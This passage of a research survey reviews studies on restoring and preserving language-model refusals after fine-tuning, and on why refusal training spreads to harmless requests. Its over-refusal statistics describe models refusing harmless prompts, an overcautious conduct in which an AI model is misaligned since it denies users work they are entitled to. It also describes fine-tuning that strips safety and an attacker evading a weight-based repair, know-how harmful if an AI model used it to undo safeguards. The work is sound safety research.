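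At 150 examples, careful selection saved about 54 examples, though given the uncertainty in both results, the saving could be anywhere from about 20 to 90. Its advantage over random selection shrank from 7.0 points at 150 examples to 0.9 at 1,000, but the number of examples saved didn't shrink in the same way, because once the random curve is nearly flat, matching even a small improvement takes many more randomly chosen examples. The apparent saving of 288 at 500 examples is unreliable because it depends on a difference of 0.9 points, about the same as the uncertainty in the random result alone.

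Spreading the examples over categories accounted for 4 of the 7 points gained at 150 examples, and using only clear refusals added the other 3. At 100 examples, most of the gain came from using only clear refusals. In a preliminary test with 50 examples of each type, clear refusals also worked better than safe answers to harmful requests or either kind of answer to harmless ones.

Pham and colleagues also tried other selection methods, such as choosing the examples most typical of each category, but ran them only once at each size. One of these methods gave 24.8% attack success with 100 examples and 26.3% with 150, so differences of a few points between single runs are weak evidence of which method is better. The abstract reports a 41% reduction in harmfulness with 0.05% more training data, which would be only 10 examples, but the closest result in the paper used 100 examples, or 0.5%.

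As Pham and colleagues added refusal examples, over-refusal on *XSTest* rose noticeably and the safety gains shrank. They conclude that a small, well-chosen set is better than a large one. Their advice about size is reasonable, but they don't compare selection methods at the same level of harmful compliance, so their results don't establish that choosing clear refusals gives a better trade-off than adding more random examples.

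### How much a model's existing refusals help

Pham and colleagues' main curve probably shows a model learning to refuse, rather than keeping refusal it already had, despite the paper's title. They call the starting model LLaMA 2 7B without mentioning the chat version, although elsewhere they list LLaMA3 and LLaMA3-Instruct separately. The results also suggest a base model. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 4, LLaMA 2 scored 2.16 with 50 random safety examples, close to the 2.09 of base LLaMA3 and well above the 1.28 of the instruct version, which had already learned to refuse.

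These scores give a rough estimate of how much existing refusals reduce the number of examples needed. LLaMA 2 would have needed about 190 random examples to match the instruct model's score with 50, and about 310 to match its score with 100, so the instruct model needed roughly a quarter to a third as many. Its newer generation could account for some of the difference, but the two base models scored almost the same.

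In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) studied how to preserve refusal during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned chat models on 1,000 examples of an ordinary task, after replacing some with harmful requests and compliant answers. Their method also trains on a separate set of safety examples and corrects the new task's gradient when it conflicts with safety.

A gradient gives the direction in which changing the weights would increase the loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. If the task gradient g and the safety gradient s have a negative dot product, a step that improves the task will make safety worse. SafeGrad then replaces g with

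g′ = g − [(g · s) / ‖s‖²] s

This removes the part of g that opposes s. For example, if s is (0, 1) and g is (3, −1), the corrected gradient is (3, 0). The model still learns the task along the first direction but no longer loses safety along the second. SafeGrad then adds the safety gradient, so each step also trains the model to answer safely.

The correction is most useful against harmful data. The average cosine between the two gradients was −0.16 with entirely harmful training data but 0.02 with harmless data, so on average harmless data produced no conflict to remove. *When Safety Routing Breaks* found that reducing conflict isn't enough to prevent damage from harmless data. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 76.2% of harmful requests after training on 100 random Alpaca examples. After training on 100 chosen for low conflict, it still complied with 52.7% or 66.7%, depending on how the researchers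 measured conflict.

Yi and colleagues varied the number of safety examples while training Gemma-3-4B on data that was 10% harmful. Harmful compliance was 4.6% with 10 safety examples, 3.5% with 20 and 3.9% with 200. They conclude that 20 are enough. With 1,000 test prompts, the difference between 10 and 20 could easily be due to chance, so 10 may have been enough too.

These small numbers depend on training the model to match the original model's probabilities for every possible next token, which gives it more information than imitating one written refusal. With 10 examples, training on written refusals left harmful compliance at 31.5%. Matching probabilities requires a copy of the original model, which a developer repairing a downloaded model may not have. It also used nearly four times as much computing, measured by GPU memory and time, as ordinary fine-tuning.

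The number of safety examples needed also depends on how much harmful data they have to counteract. When Yi and colleagues simply mixed 100 safety examples into the training data, harmful compliance was 3.1% with 50 harmful examples but 37.5% with 250. With SafeGrad, the rates were 3.3% and 4.2%. The researchers measured accuracy on the new task but not over-refusal, so the safer models may also have refused more borderline requests.

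*DataRx* (2026) studied how to preserve refusal during further training, and measured both harmful compliance and over-refusal. It trained three chat models on arithmetic word problems and varied the share of safety data in the mix. Lower harmful compliance generally came with more over-refusal on *XSTest*. With the Aegis safety dataset, a few examples sharply reduced harmful compliance, but a larger share sometimes increased it again. The researchers suggest that the model may have overfitted to the limited range of risks in the selected examples.

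### Choosing the requests a model fails on

Another way to use fewer examples is to choose requests that the model handles badly. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) tried this in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* on two chat models, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. Both models were undamaged, so the training was meant to strengthen an existing refusal boundary rather than restore a lost one.

Gupta and colleagues began with 5,000 harmful jailbreak prompts and had the model answer each one 64 times. Three judge models voted on whether each answer was harmful, and the researchers used the share of harmful answers as the prompt's difficulty score. For the 8B model, 2,607 prompts never produced a harmful answer and 5 always did. The researchers kept the other 2,388 and paired each with one of the model's own harmless answers, so they didn't need people to write answers.

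They then trained one copy of the model on the hardest half of these prompts and another on a random half. They trained two more copies on the same harmful prompts, alternating with an equal number of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. Each harmful prompt had the same answer every time it was used, so the hard and random sets differed only in which prompts they contained.

The table shows the results on new harmful prompts and harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks. The separation, d′, is calculated from the reported rates. Any answer to a harmful prompt counts as a refusal if the judges considered the answer safe.

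| Training | 8B: harmful compliance | 8B: harmless refused | 8B: d′ | 3B: harmful compliance | 3B: harmless refused | 3B: d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 2.0 | 20.1% | 14.3% | 1.9 |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 1.0 | 1.1% | 90.0% | 1.0 |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 1.1 | 0.9% | 91.4% | 1.0 |
| Hardest half plus harmless | 5.1% | 49.0% | 1.7 | 3.4% | 66.2% | 1.4 |
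| Random half plus harmless | 7.9% | 30.0% | 1.9 | 6.8% | 52.4% | 1.4 |

Training only on harmful prompts nearly eliminated harmful compliance, but the models then refused at least 79% of the harmless prompts. Even on harmless prompts that didn't resemble jailbreaks, the refusal rate rose from about 5% to between 32% and 55%. Training on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts had a much smaller effect, so the harmful prompts caused most of the increase.

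The drop in d′ shows that the models had become worse at telling harmful jailbreaks from harmless imitations. Adding harmless prompts recovered much of the lost separation, but none of the trained models clearly exceeded the original. The mixed training is probably more useful in practice, but harmful compliance rose by 2 to 6 points, so it isn't the strictly better trade-off that Gupta and colleagues describe.

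Choosing the hardest prompts made little difference when the models were trained only on harmful prompts. When the training data also included harmless prompts, choosing the hardest ones lowered harmful compliance by about 3 points but raised refusals of harmless prompts by 19 points on the 8B model and 14 on the 3B model. Training on harder prompts therefore seems to have made the models refuse more often without making them more accurate.

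Gupta and colleagues used only one random seed, and their 3-point advantage is smaller than the typical difference between seeds that Cao and colleagues found. In 4 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset that Cao and colleagues tested, the seed determined whether the refusal boundary counted as weakened. Cao and colleagues studied damage to the boundary, and repairs may vary less, but confirming the advantage still requires repeated runs. Both of Gupta and colleagues' models changed in the same direction, which gives the advantage some support.

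To save labels, current evidence supports selecting clear refusals from many categories more strongly than selecting examples by difficulty. Pham and colleagues found that the first method did better at several training set sizes, and they repeated the main comparisons. Gupta and colleagues, who selected by difficulty, reported results at only one size for each model. Selecting by difficulty is still useful for finding a model's weak points, but it required generating 320,000 answers per model and judging each one three times.

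Gupta and colleagues' method could also work poorly on a badly damaged model. If a prompt produces a harmful answer 99% of the time and the answers are independent, there is a 53% chance that all 64 will be harmful. The method would then discard the prompt because it has no safe answer to train on. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a stronger model could supply safe answers for these prompts.

### Restoring refusals after damage

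*When Safety Routing Breaks* tests repair more directly. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B extra refusal training on either 256 or about 10,000 harmful requests. None of the resulting models complied with any HEx-PHI request. Training on 100 Alpaca examples then raised the two Llama versions' harmful compliance to 85.7% and 59.6%.

Ten safety examples reversed this damage, and 50 reversed the damage from 5,000 Alpaca examples. The larger training set had left the two Llama versions complying with 74.8% and 67.6% of harmful requests, not consistently more than the smaller set had. A damaged model's harmful-compliance rate may therefore be a poor guide to how many safety examples it needs, although the researchers don't establish that 10 would have failed after the larger set.

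These counts are far below the several hundred examples that base models needed. What the damaged models retained explains only part of the difference, because the tests and training setups also differed. Pham and colleagues tested models on jailbreaks, which are harder to refuse than HEx-PHI's plain requests. Their team and Bianchi's also mixed the safety examples into 20,000 others. With 100 safety examples, a training batch of 128 contained fewer than one on average. A separate repair phase can use safety examples in every batch, which gives each one much more influence.

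The models could still refuse to some extent. Without further training, the researchers began each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". Harmful compliance then fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama version with 256 extra refusal examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000. More refusal training before the damage may therefore make the boundary easier to restore, although the two versions had also lost different amounts of refusal.

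The researchers checked the repaired models' general abilities but not their over-refusal. Most scores changed by only a few points. The exception was BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about short passages. In the versions with 10,000 extra refusal examples, accuracy fell by 11 points on Llama and 13 on Qwen after full fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples and then repair with 50 safety examples. With LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, accuracy changed by about one point at most. BoolQ is scored by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers, so outright refusals can't explain the drop. It still shows that even a small repair can affect harmless tasks.

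Two successful dataset sizes are too few to plot how restoration varies with the number of examples. Fewer than 10 examples might also have worked, particularly if the researchers had selected them carefully, since Zhang and colleagues report restoring refusal with one.

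## Whether one refusal example is enough

Zhang and colleagues repaired four damaged open models with a single refusal example. Other researchers who tried the same repair got mixed results. The repaired models may also have started refusing more borderline requests, which the original tests didn't include.

### Choosing the example

Zhang and colleagues collected 256 harmful requests, mostly from earlier attempts to provoke chatbots, and had Llama-2-7B-Chat write a refusal for each. They wanted an example that would bring back the original model's behavior on harmful requests without disturbing the damaged model's new skill. In their formula, w is a list of 256 zeros and ones that marks which examples to train on. The best w minimizes

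E_harm[KL(π₀ ‖ π_w)] + E_task[KL(π\* ‖ π_w)] + λ‖w‖²

Here π₀ is the original model, π\* is the damaged one, and π_w is the damaged model after training on the selected examples. KL measures how far one model's answer probabilities are from another's. The average over harmful requests is small if the repaired model responds to them as the original did, and the average over task requests is small if it still does the new task as the damaged model did. The last term discourages large selections, but it can't affect a choice between single examples because ‖w‖² is 1 for all of them.

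The search has two levels because each selection needs its own training run before it can be scored. Zhang and colleagues used an optimization method that handles both levels together. With only 256 candidates, a developer could also try them all. *TRACE* reports about 15 seconds for one such repair of Llama-3.1-8B, so 256 repairs would take about an hour, plus scoring time.

In the chosen example, a user asks how to bypass system security checks, and the assistant briefly apologizes and tells the user to follow security guidelines. Zhang and colleagues trained each damaged open model on this example for 10 epochs, or passes through the data. With one example, each epoch is a single update, so the repair took 10 updates.

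The repair uses one refusal example, but choosing it took much more labeled data. The search used 256 refusal examples and scored them on other harmful requests and task requests. The scoring requests needed no written answers, because the target probabilities came from the original and damaged models, but someone had to know which requests were harmful. A developer who copies the published example avoids this work, but the example may not suit a different model with different damage.

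The scoring formula also has no term for borderline requests, so it can't penalize an example for making the model refuse them. A developer could add a third average, taken over borderline requests, with the original model's answers as the target.

### Results on damaged models

The table shows harmful compliance on HEx-PHI's 330 requests before and after the repair.

| Damaging data | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
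|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.5% | 23.6% | 12.1% |
| 100 harmful examples | 95.5% → 0.0% | 98.5% → 16.4% | 98.8% → 10.0% |
| 1,000 harmful examples | 99.4% → 0.0% | 100% → 17.0% | 100% → 10.6% |
| 100 harmful examples plus a harmful answer to the repair question | 95.8% → 0.0% | 98.5% → 16.4% | 100% → 10.3% |
| Dialogue summaries | 30.9% → 0.0% | 45.2% → 18.5% | 33.9% → 10.3% |
| Dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 99.1% → 0.0% | 98.5% → 17.0% | 99.1% → 10.6% |

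The repair worked about as well on models damaged with 1,000 harmful examples as on models damaged with 100. It also worked when the model had learned from the damaging data to answer the same question used in the repair. Scores on database queries, arithmetic word problems and dialogue summaries stayed within 0.3 points of the damaged models' scores.

The models adapted the refusal they learned to new requests. In one published transcript, the repaired Llama-3.1-8B declined to help with materials for a pipe bomb, then told the user to follow safety guidelines. The wording is close to that of the training example, but the reply names the new subject.

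Mistral's result is less reassuring than the others because restoring the model's original behavior doesn't give it a dependable refusal boundary. Even before it was damaged, the model refused so rarely that Lee and colleagues left it out of their study.

Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 10 refusal examples, the minimum OpenAI's training service accepts, so their result doesn't show whether one is enough. The 10 examples cut harmful compliance from 12.4% to zero in the model previously trained on database queries, and from 96.4% to zero in the model previously trained on 100 harmful examples.

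On the open models, adding more refusal examples hardly improved safety and noticeably lowered accuracy on database queries, so Zhang and colleagues recommend using just one. But if every set gets ten epochs, the model also receives more updates from 100 examples than from one, unless all 100 fit in one batch. The extra updates, rather than the extra examples, could have lowered accuracy.

### Which refusal to use

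Zhang and colleagues also compared refusals on different subjects, using a copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat that complied with 95.2% of harmful requests. A refusal to write ransomware lowered harmful compliance to 16.4%, and a refusal to give personal financial advice lowered it to 15.2%. A refusal to explain how to counterfeit money lowered it to 0.6%. Three general refusals, including the one about security checks, lowered it to 0.0%, 0.0% and 0.3%.

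Even the ransomware example removed more than four-fifths of the harmful compliance. One example left an average of 7.4% across the 11 specific subjects. Much of the effect therefore doesn't depend on finding the best example, though a model repaired with a poor one can still answer dozens of harmful requests. The model repaired with the ransomware example complied with 54 HEx-PHI requests, and since each category has 30, its failures spanned at least two categories. Each subject had only one example, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the wording.

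In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran their search on 10,000 examples from each of three public datasets. In one dataset, the best example it found was the request "Tell me something bad" with the answer "I don't understand what you're asking for." The request is hardly harmful, and the answer expresses confusion rather than an objection. Training on this pair still reduced Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance from 95.5% to zero. The pair seems unlikely to teach a model which requests are harmful, so the result suggests that a damaged model still recognizes harm and needs only a push toward declining. But a general push toward declining could also affect vague or borderline requests.

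Zhang and colleagues conclude that the meaning of the refusal matters, not its wording or which model wrote it. Their evidence on authorship is weak because the published examples seem to be mixed up. The answers attributed to Mistral and Qwen are each identical to an answer from a public dataset. In the example attributed to GPT-4.1, the request is for help getting away with a crime, but the answer is about security checks.

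### Why one example might stand in for many

Zhang and colleagues explain their result by the concentration of refusal gradients in a few directions. For each weight matrix, they used singular value decomposition to write an example's gradient, G, as a sum of simple patterns,

G = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where each σ gives the strength of a pattern, starting with the strongest. On Llama-3.1-8B, the 10 strongest patterns held 85% of the gradient's total squared size, the top 20 held 92% and the top 100 held 96%. If refusals on different subjects all move the weights along the same few patterns, one example could do the work of many.

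To check this, Zhang and colleagues compared the gradient of each general refusal with the average gradient of the whole candidate set. They measured the overlap as

φ = ‖UᵀŪ‖² / min(r, R)

where U contains r directions from the single example and Ū contains R directions from the average. An overlap of 1 means that the smaller set of directions lies entirely within the space of the larger one, and 0 means that the two are perpendicular. On Llama-3.1-8B, the three general refusals had overlaps of 0.83 to 0.88.

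How significant these values are depends on how many directions the comparison included. Two unrelated sets of directions in n dimensions have an expected overlap of R/n, where R is the size of the larger set. With 20 directions in 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.005, so 0.88 would be strong evidence. But an average over 256 examples can involve thousands of directions, and including all of them would almost guarantee a high overlap. The published formula doesn't specify how many directions to include. It also leaves out how strong each pattern is and which way it moves the weights.

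Zhang and colleagues don't compare the refusal gradients with those of short harmless examples, which might be equally concentrated, since some of the concentration comes from brevity alone. They also report overlaps only for the general refusals. If overlap explains why those work best, the ransomware refusal should have a lower overlap. They describe the main refusal directions as nearly opposite to the gradients of harmful training. Yi and colleagues' average cosine of −0.16 suggests much weaker opposition, although they compared whole gradients rather than the strongest directions.

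A more direct test changed the damaged models' weights only along the strongest directions of the refusal gradient. With 20 to 50 directions, refusal returned to about its original level. A small set of directions can therefore be enough for a repair, but this doesn't show that all refusal examples share them.

Lee and colleagues tested a related repair that needs no labels. They subtracted the original weights from the damaged ones and removed the two strongest patterns in the difference. This restored refusal in four models that had been damaged by short training runs on only the attention layers. On Llama-3.1-8B, the repair worked less well after ordinary changes to the damaging training, and it failed when an attacker spread the damage across more patterns. Damage isn't always concentrated in a few patterns, so a repair needs testing on models damaged in several ways.

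### What the convergence theorem covers

Zhang and colleagues also prove a theorem about how quickly the repair can fit its training data. Let L be the loss on the repair data, L\* its lowest possible value, and g its gradient. The theorem makes two main assumptions. The first concerns the curvature of the loss, which describes how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Near each point in training, the curvature must be at most ℓ in any direction and add up to at most ℓr over all directions, where r is the effective rank. The second is that the gradient stays large while the loss is far from its minimum:

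½‖g‖² ≥ μ(L − L\*)

An update with step size η then gives

L_new ≤ L_old − η‖g‖² + ½η²ℓr‖g‖²

If η is at most 1/(ℓr), the last term cancels no more than half of the improvement, so the loss falls by at least ½η‖g‖². The second assumption turns this into

L_new − L\* ≤ (1 − μη)(L_old − L\*)

Each update therefore removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining excess loss. With the largest allowed step size, reducing the excess loss to ε takes at most about

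r × (ℓ/μ) × ln[(L_start − L\*)/ε]

updates. The total number of weights doesn't appear in this formula. More damage can raise the starting loss, but that affects the result only through a logarithm. This agrees with experiments in which the repair converged within 10 epochs on Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, and after damage from 10, 100 or 1,000 harmful examples.

The bound is too loose to predict those ten updates. Even in the most favorable case, where ℓ/μ is 1, it allows about 92 updates for a hundredfold reduction in excess loss with an effective rank of 20. The link to the gradient analysis is also indirect, because Zhang and colleagues measured how concentrated the gradient was, while the theorem assumes concentrated curvature.

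More importantly, the theorem limits the number of training steps, not the number of examples needed to generalize. Its loss covers only the examples in the repair, so a model could fit the refusal about security checks perfectly and still answer every other harmful request, or fit it by refusing everything. Because both outcomes are compatible with the theorem, the case for one example depends on the experiments.

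### Tests by other researchers

*TRACE* gives the most informative outside test because it used the same question about security checks with nearly the same answer. It trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B on harmful data, sometimes mixed with data from an ordinary task. The table shows how many answers to harmful requests a classifier rated safe before and after the repair.

| Damaging data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
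|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 18% → 100% | 3% → 36% |
| 500 harmful examples | 10% → 67% | 5% → 53% |
| 1,000 harmful examples | 11% → 13% | 2% → 2% |
| Dialogue summaries and 500 harmful examples | 11% → 47% | 2% → 24% |
| Database queries and 500 harmful examples | 20% → 35% | 4% → 7% |
| Arithmetic word problems and 500 harmful examples | 12% → 33% | 1% → 40% |

The best Llama result confirms that one example can repair a badly damaged model, but the other results contradict the claim that the repair works regardless of how much harmful data caused the damage. The 100, 500 and 1,000 harmful examples came from different datasets, so the decline on Llama could reflect the kind of data as well as the amount. On Qwen, training on the same 100 harmful examples for 30 epochs instead of 5 reduced the share of safe answers after repair from 36% to 23%.

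The failure rates may be somewhat exaggerated. When another model judged the answers of an unrepaired model trained on the 500 harmful examples, it counted 58% as refusals, whereas the classifiers had rated no more than 10% of such a model's answers safe. *TRACE* doesn't report this second judge's results for the one-example repair.

*SLDR* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested the repair on models trained to classify the sentiment of movie reviews. When harmful examples made up 10% of the training data, the repair reduced Llama-3.1-8B's unsafe answers from 11.4% to 3.9% on test questions from the same dataset as the harmful examples. On three other tests, unsafe answers increased, from 15.8% to 22.5% on DirectHarm4, from 12.5% to 17.5% on HarmBench, and from 11.0% to 15.5% on HEx-PHI. The HEx-PHI increase alone could be due to chance, but unsafe answers rose on all three tests.

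Both studies proposed competing methods, which may have been tuned more than the one-example repair. The studies also used different damaging data and training settings from the original. Even so, a developer who copies the published example will probably face similar differences, so the original zeros are a poor predictor of how the example will perform on another model.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues got much lower rates with their own repair. Unsafe answers from the sentiment model fell to 0.3% with 30 refusal examples and to zero with 100, and using 300 or 500 brought no further benefit. Unlike the original training recipe, their method also trains an add-on for only two layers and uses it only for requests whose activations resemble those of known harmful ones. These results are evidence that a small set can work well, but they don't show that 30 examples would beat one under the original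 recipe.

### The missing test of over-refusal

In their ICLR 2026 abstract, Zhang and colleagues claim to recover safety fully "without sacrificing utility". They measured utility on the three training tasks, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 80 open-ended questions on subjects such as writing and science. Llama-2-7B-Chat's scores on the knowledge test and the open-ended questions were almost unchanged after the repair, which rules out widespread refusal of ordinary requests. But they report no results on XSTest, OR-Bench or any other set of borderline requests, in either the main experiments or the appendix. The only harmless request for which they print a repaired model's full answer is a math problem about the price of watermelons.

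In all 39 comparisons in the main experiment, the repaired model complied with fewer harmful requests than the original had, which gives some reason for concern about overrefusal. A lower refusal threshold would have this effect, and it would also make the model refuse more borderline requests. Mistral's harmful compliance, for example, fell from 23.6% before the damage to 16.4% after the repair. Suppose that every answer that didn't comply was a refusal and that the model's separation, d′, stayed at its original level. If the original model refused 10% of borderline requests, the repaired one would refuse about 15%.

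Zhang and colleagues observed over-refusal in the version of their repair that changes the weights only along the strongest patterns. They multiplied the change by a coefficient α and tested it on Llama-2-7B-Chat after the model had been trained on database queries and harmful examples. Harmful compliance dropped sharply once α passed 0.8. Above 1.2, performance on database queries fell quickly because the model had begun to refuse them. They recommend a value between 1.0 and 1.2.

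That range is narrow, and it is based on requests that are far from the refusal boundary. A model that refuses database queries at one value of α probably already refuses borderline requests at lower values. For a product that handles medical or computer-security questions, the safe range could be even narrower, or no value of α might remove harmful compliance without causing over-refusal.

Other researchers found that the repair sometimes lowered accuracy on plainly harmless tasks. In *TRACE*, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on database queries fell from 81% to 19% after the one-example repair, although accuracy changed by about a point at most in five other combinations of model and task. In Zhang, Yuan and colleagues' tests, accuracy at classifying news articles fell from 83% to 76%. Neither result shows how many of the new errors were refusals.

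Testing whether the model still responds selectively is especially important when a repair uses a single repeated answer. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes a control experiment in which the refusal data contained only 1 or 154 distinct answers, versus 1,000 in the ordinary data. The researchers could not tell whether training had preserved safety or the models had lost the ability to respond selectively. They suggest using more varied refusals or adding ordinary harmless examples.

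*PatchBench* (Canesse, 2026) tests for over-refusal close to the repaired behavior. For each harmful prompt that a model wrongly answered, it adds harmful variants, harmless prompts with a similar structure, and harmless prompts that reuse the key words. Canesse designed the test for steering methods, but it would also suit a one-example repair. For the example about bypassing security checks, a developer could ask the model how to disable a shop's alarm before a burglary, how to speed up a computer's startup checks, and how to get through airport security faster. After a precise repair, the model should refuse only the burglary question.

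## Why refusal training spreads to harmless requests

Training a model to refuse harmful requests often makes it refuse harmless ones too. For example, after Gupta and colleagues trained two chat models only on harmful jailbreak prompts, the models refused most harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks.

Researchers have proposed three causes. Harmful requests contain a lot of harmless wording, which a model may learn to associate with refusal. The weight changes that teach a model to refuse harmful requests may also push it toward refusing borderline ones. And a model may treat harmful and borderline requests as similar before safety training begins. These explanations overlap, and more than one could be right.

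### Harmless wording in harmful requests

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) defines a "refusal trigger" as harmless wording that a model has come to associate with refusal. One example is a request for help creating a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as genuine users. Asking for help, making a video and endorsing a product are all harmless, but the model learns to refuse the whole request, and the training data doesn't indicate which part made it harmful.

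To isolate the triggers, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful training request, then rewrite the request to keep those events and remove the harm. If GPT-4o refused the new version, they repeated the process. A request about breaking into a locked filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving documents legally and securely.

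GPT-4o also wrote three paraphrases of each harmless version, each further from the original. The closest kept every object and action but changed the words. The next could drop one element, such as the word "legally". The most distant could drop several, which turned the filing-cabinet request into a general question about safely obtaining documents from an office.

Xue and colleagues tested these requests on two models before and after refusal training. One was an "uncensored" version of Llama-3-8B, which complied with most harmful requests, so training it to refuse amounted to a repair. The other was Llama-2-7B-Chat, which they trained on refusals that began with a few compliant words. Both models trained on the loss

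α × (loss on refusal examples) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless examples)

with α set to 1, which uses refusals only, or to 0.2. The table shows how often the models refused the harmless requests.

| Harmless request | Llama-3, before | Llama-3, refusals only | Llama-3, mixed data | Llama-2, before | Llama-2, refusals only | Llama-2, mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless version | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% | 22.2% | 94.7% | 66.9% |
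| Reworded | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% | 16.6% | 94.4% | 66.1% |
| One element dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 92.0% | 62.3% |
| Several elements dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% | 3.2% | 61.9% | 31.7% |

The refusals-only results for Llama-3 are hard to interpret without a refusal rate for unrelated requests, because a model that refused everything would also score close to 100%. The mixed-data results are better evidence, because refusal fell from 71% to 45% as the requests became less similar to the harmful originals, which the trigger explanation predicts.

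Xue and colleagues also compared activations in Llama-2 after refusals-only training. Among ordinary requests from the Koala dialogue collection, the ones the model refused were closer to the triggers than the ones it answered. This correlation doesn't establish that the triggers caused the refusals.

Another of their results is harder to reconcile with the trigger explanation. After training on refusals mixed with about 22,000 Alpaca examples, the uncensored Llama-3 refused 57% of the Koala requests but 96% of arithmetic word problems and 99% of database queries. Xue and colleagues point out that database terms such as "drop" and "inject" can sound dangerous, but arithmetic problems have no such vocabulary.

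The model may have fit the training data by answering requests worded like Alpaca's and refusing everything else, largely regardless of harm. That would also explain why a much smaller set of harmless examples worked better. When Xue and colleagues replaced Alpaca with 248 harmless versions of the harmful requests, paired with helpful answers, refusals of arithmetic problems fell to 1%. The harmful and harmless examples now had similar wording, so this shortcut no longer worked. The model still refused 59% of OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts, compared with 17% before refusal training, and it complied with 2.1% of HEx-PHI's harmful requests instead of none.

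### Weight changes that favor refusal

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* looks for the cause in the gradients of individual examples. Like Zhang and colleagues, the researchers found that refusal gradients lay mostly along a few directions. These gradients were also more similar to one another than the gradients for answering borderline requests were. The researchers then computed the gradient a borderline request would produce if its target were a refusal. The harmful examples' gradients were closer to this gradient than to the one for the correct, helpful answer.

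Their Proposition 1 describes what follows from this. For a borderline request x, the model's preference for refusing is

m = log P(refusal | x) − log P(helpful answer | x)

Let g′ be the gradient for refusing x, g the gradient for answering it, and ḡ the average gradient of the refusal examples. A small training step of size η on the refusal examples changes the preference by approximately

η (g′ − g) · ḡ

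If the product is positive, learning to refuse harmful requests makes the model more inclined to refuse x. The proposition divides the product into two parts. A is the part that lies within the strongest directions of the refusal gradients, and R is the part outside them:

A = P(g′ − g) · Pḡ

R = (I − P)(g′ − g) · (I − P)ḡ

Here P keeps only the components along the strongest directions, and I − P keeps the rest. If A is greater than |R|, then A + R is positive, so a small enough step increases the preference for refusal.

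The researchers tested this condition on 200 borderline requests in three chat models, after each of five passes through the training data. It held in 70% to 84% of cases. The predicted changes in preference correlated only weakly (0.24 to 0.37) with the actual changes after a full training step, so the formula captures a tendency but does not reliably predict the change for any single request.

The few strongest directions may also matter less than the explanation suggests. Although they contained most of the average refusal gradient, the median ratio of their contribution (A) to the size of the contribution from all other directions (|R|) was only 1.16 to 1.25. The other directions' contribution was thus typically at least 80% as large. The researchers don't claim that these gradients are the only cause of over-refusal.

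Refusals often use the same phrases, which could make their gradients similar regardless of the request. To test this, the researchers paired ordinary harmless requests with the same 200 refusals they had used for harmful requests. The ten strongest directions accounted for 78% of the total squared gradient for harmful requests with refusals, 57% for harmless requests with refusals, and 29% for harmless requests with helpful answers. The repeated wording therefore explains much, but not all, of the concentration. *Refuse without Refusal* also finds that the stock refusal statement contributes significantly to false refusals.

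Some of the remaining difference could come from the choice of requests. The researchers took some of the harmful requests from AdvBench, which contains many near-duplicates. Near-duplicates would have similar gradients even if harmful requests in general were as varied as harmless ones.

Their remedy, GOAL, removes the part of each borderline example's gradient that lies along the ten strongest refusal directions. Although the gradient comes from a helpful answer, the researchers found that in 70% to 76% of cases, a step along that part raised the probability of a refusal by a larger factor than the probability of the helpful answer. GOAL also trains the model to keep its activations for harmful requests separate from those for borderline ones.

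The researchers trained four chat models on 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary harmless ones and 100 borderline ones. The table shows the share of harmless test prompts that the models answered. OKTest's prompts came from different sources than the training data.

| Model | OR-Bench hard: original | Ordinary training | GOAL | OKTest: original | Ordinary training | GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
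| Gemma-7B | 62.3% | 58.1% | 70.1% | 64.0% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 26.5% | 66.0% | 77.0% | 76.0% | 92.3% | 97.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 20.0% | 59.0% | 73.0% | 72.0% | 94.0% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.4% | 86.0% | 86.1% | 96.0% | 96.7% | 99.0% |

On 100 harmful requests, models trained with GOAL gave safe answers at least as often as models given ordinary training. But on the two Llama models, ordinary training on the same 500 examples achieved about three-quarters of GOAL's improvement on OR-Bench, so including correctly answered borderline requests mattered more for those models than changing the requests' gradients.

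One control result also raises doubts about how GOAL works. Llama-2-7B answered 66.0% of the OR-Bench prompts after ordinary training and 72.0% when the researchers removed the refusal directions. When they removed ten random directions instead, it answered 59.7%. Removing random directions should have almost no effect, because the model had more than a million trainable weights and ten random directions should hold less than a hundred-thousandth of a gradient's squared length. The unexplained drop from removing them is about as large as the gain from removing the refusal directions.

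Simply giving the refusal examples less weight worked poorly. At half the usual weight, Llama-2-7B answered 68.6% of the OR-Bench prompts, but its share of safe answers to harmful requests fell from 96% to 86%.

### Similarity from before safety training

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, trace over-refusal to the base model. They trained three base models on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals. As training progressed, refusals of harmful and borderline requests rose together. During the early and middle parts of training, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had about a 10% probability of refusing even a request to describe how a hurricane forms.

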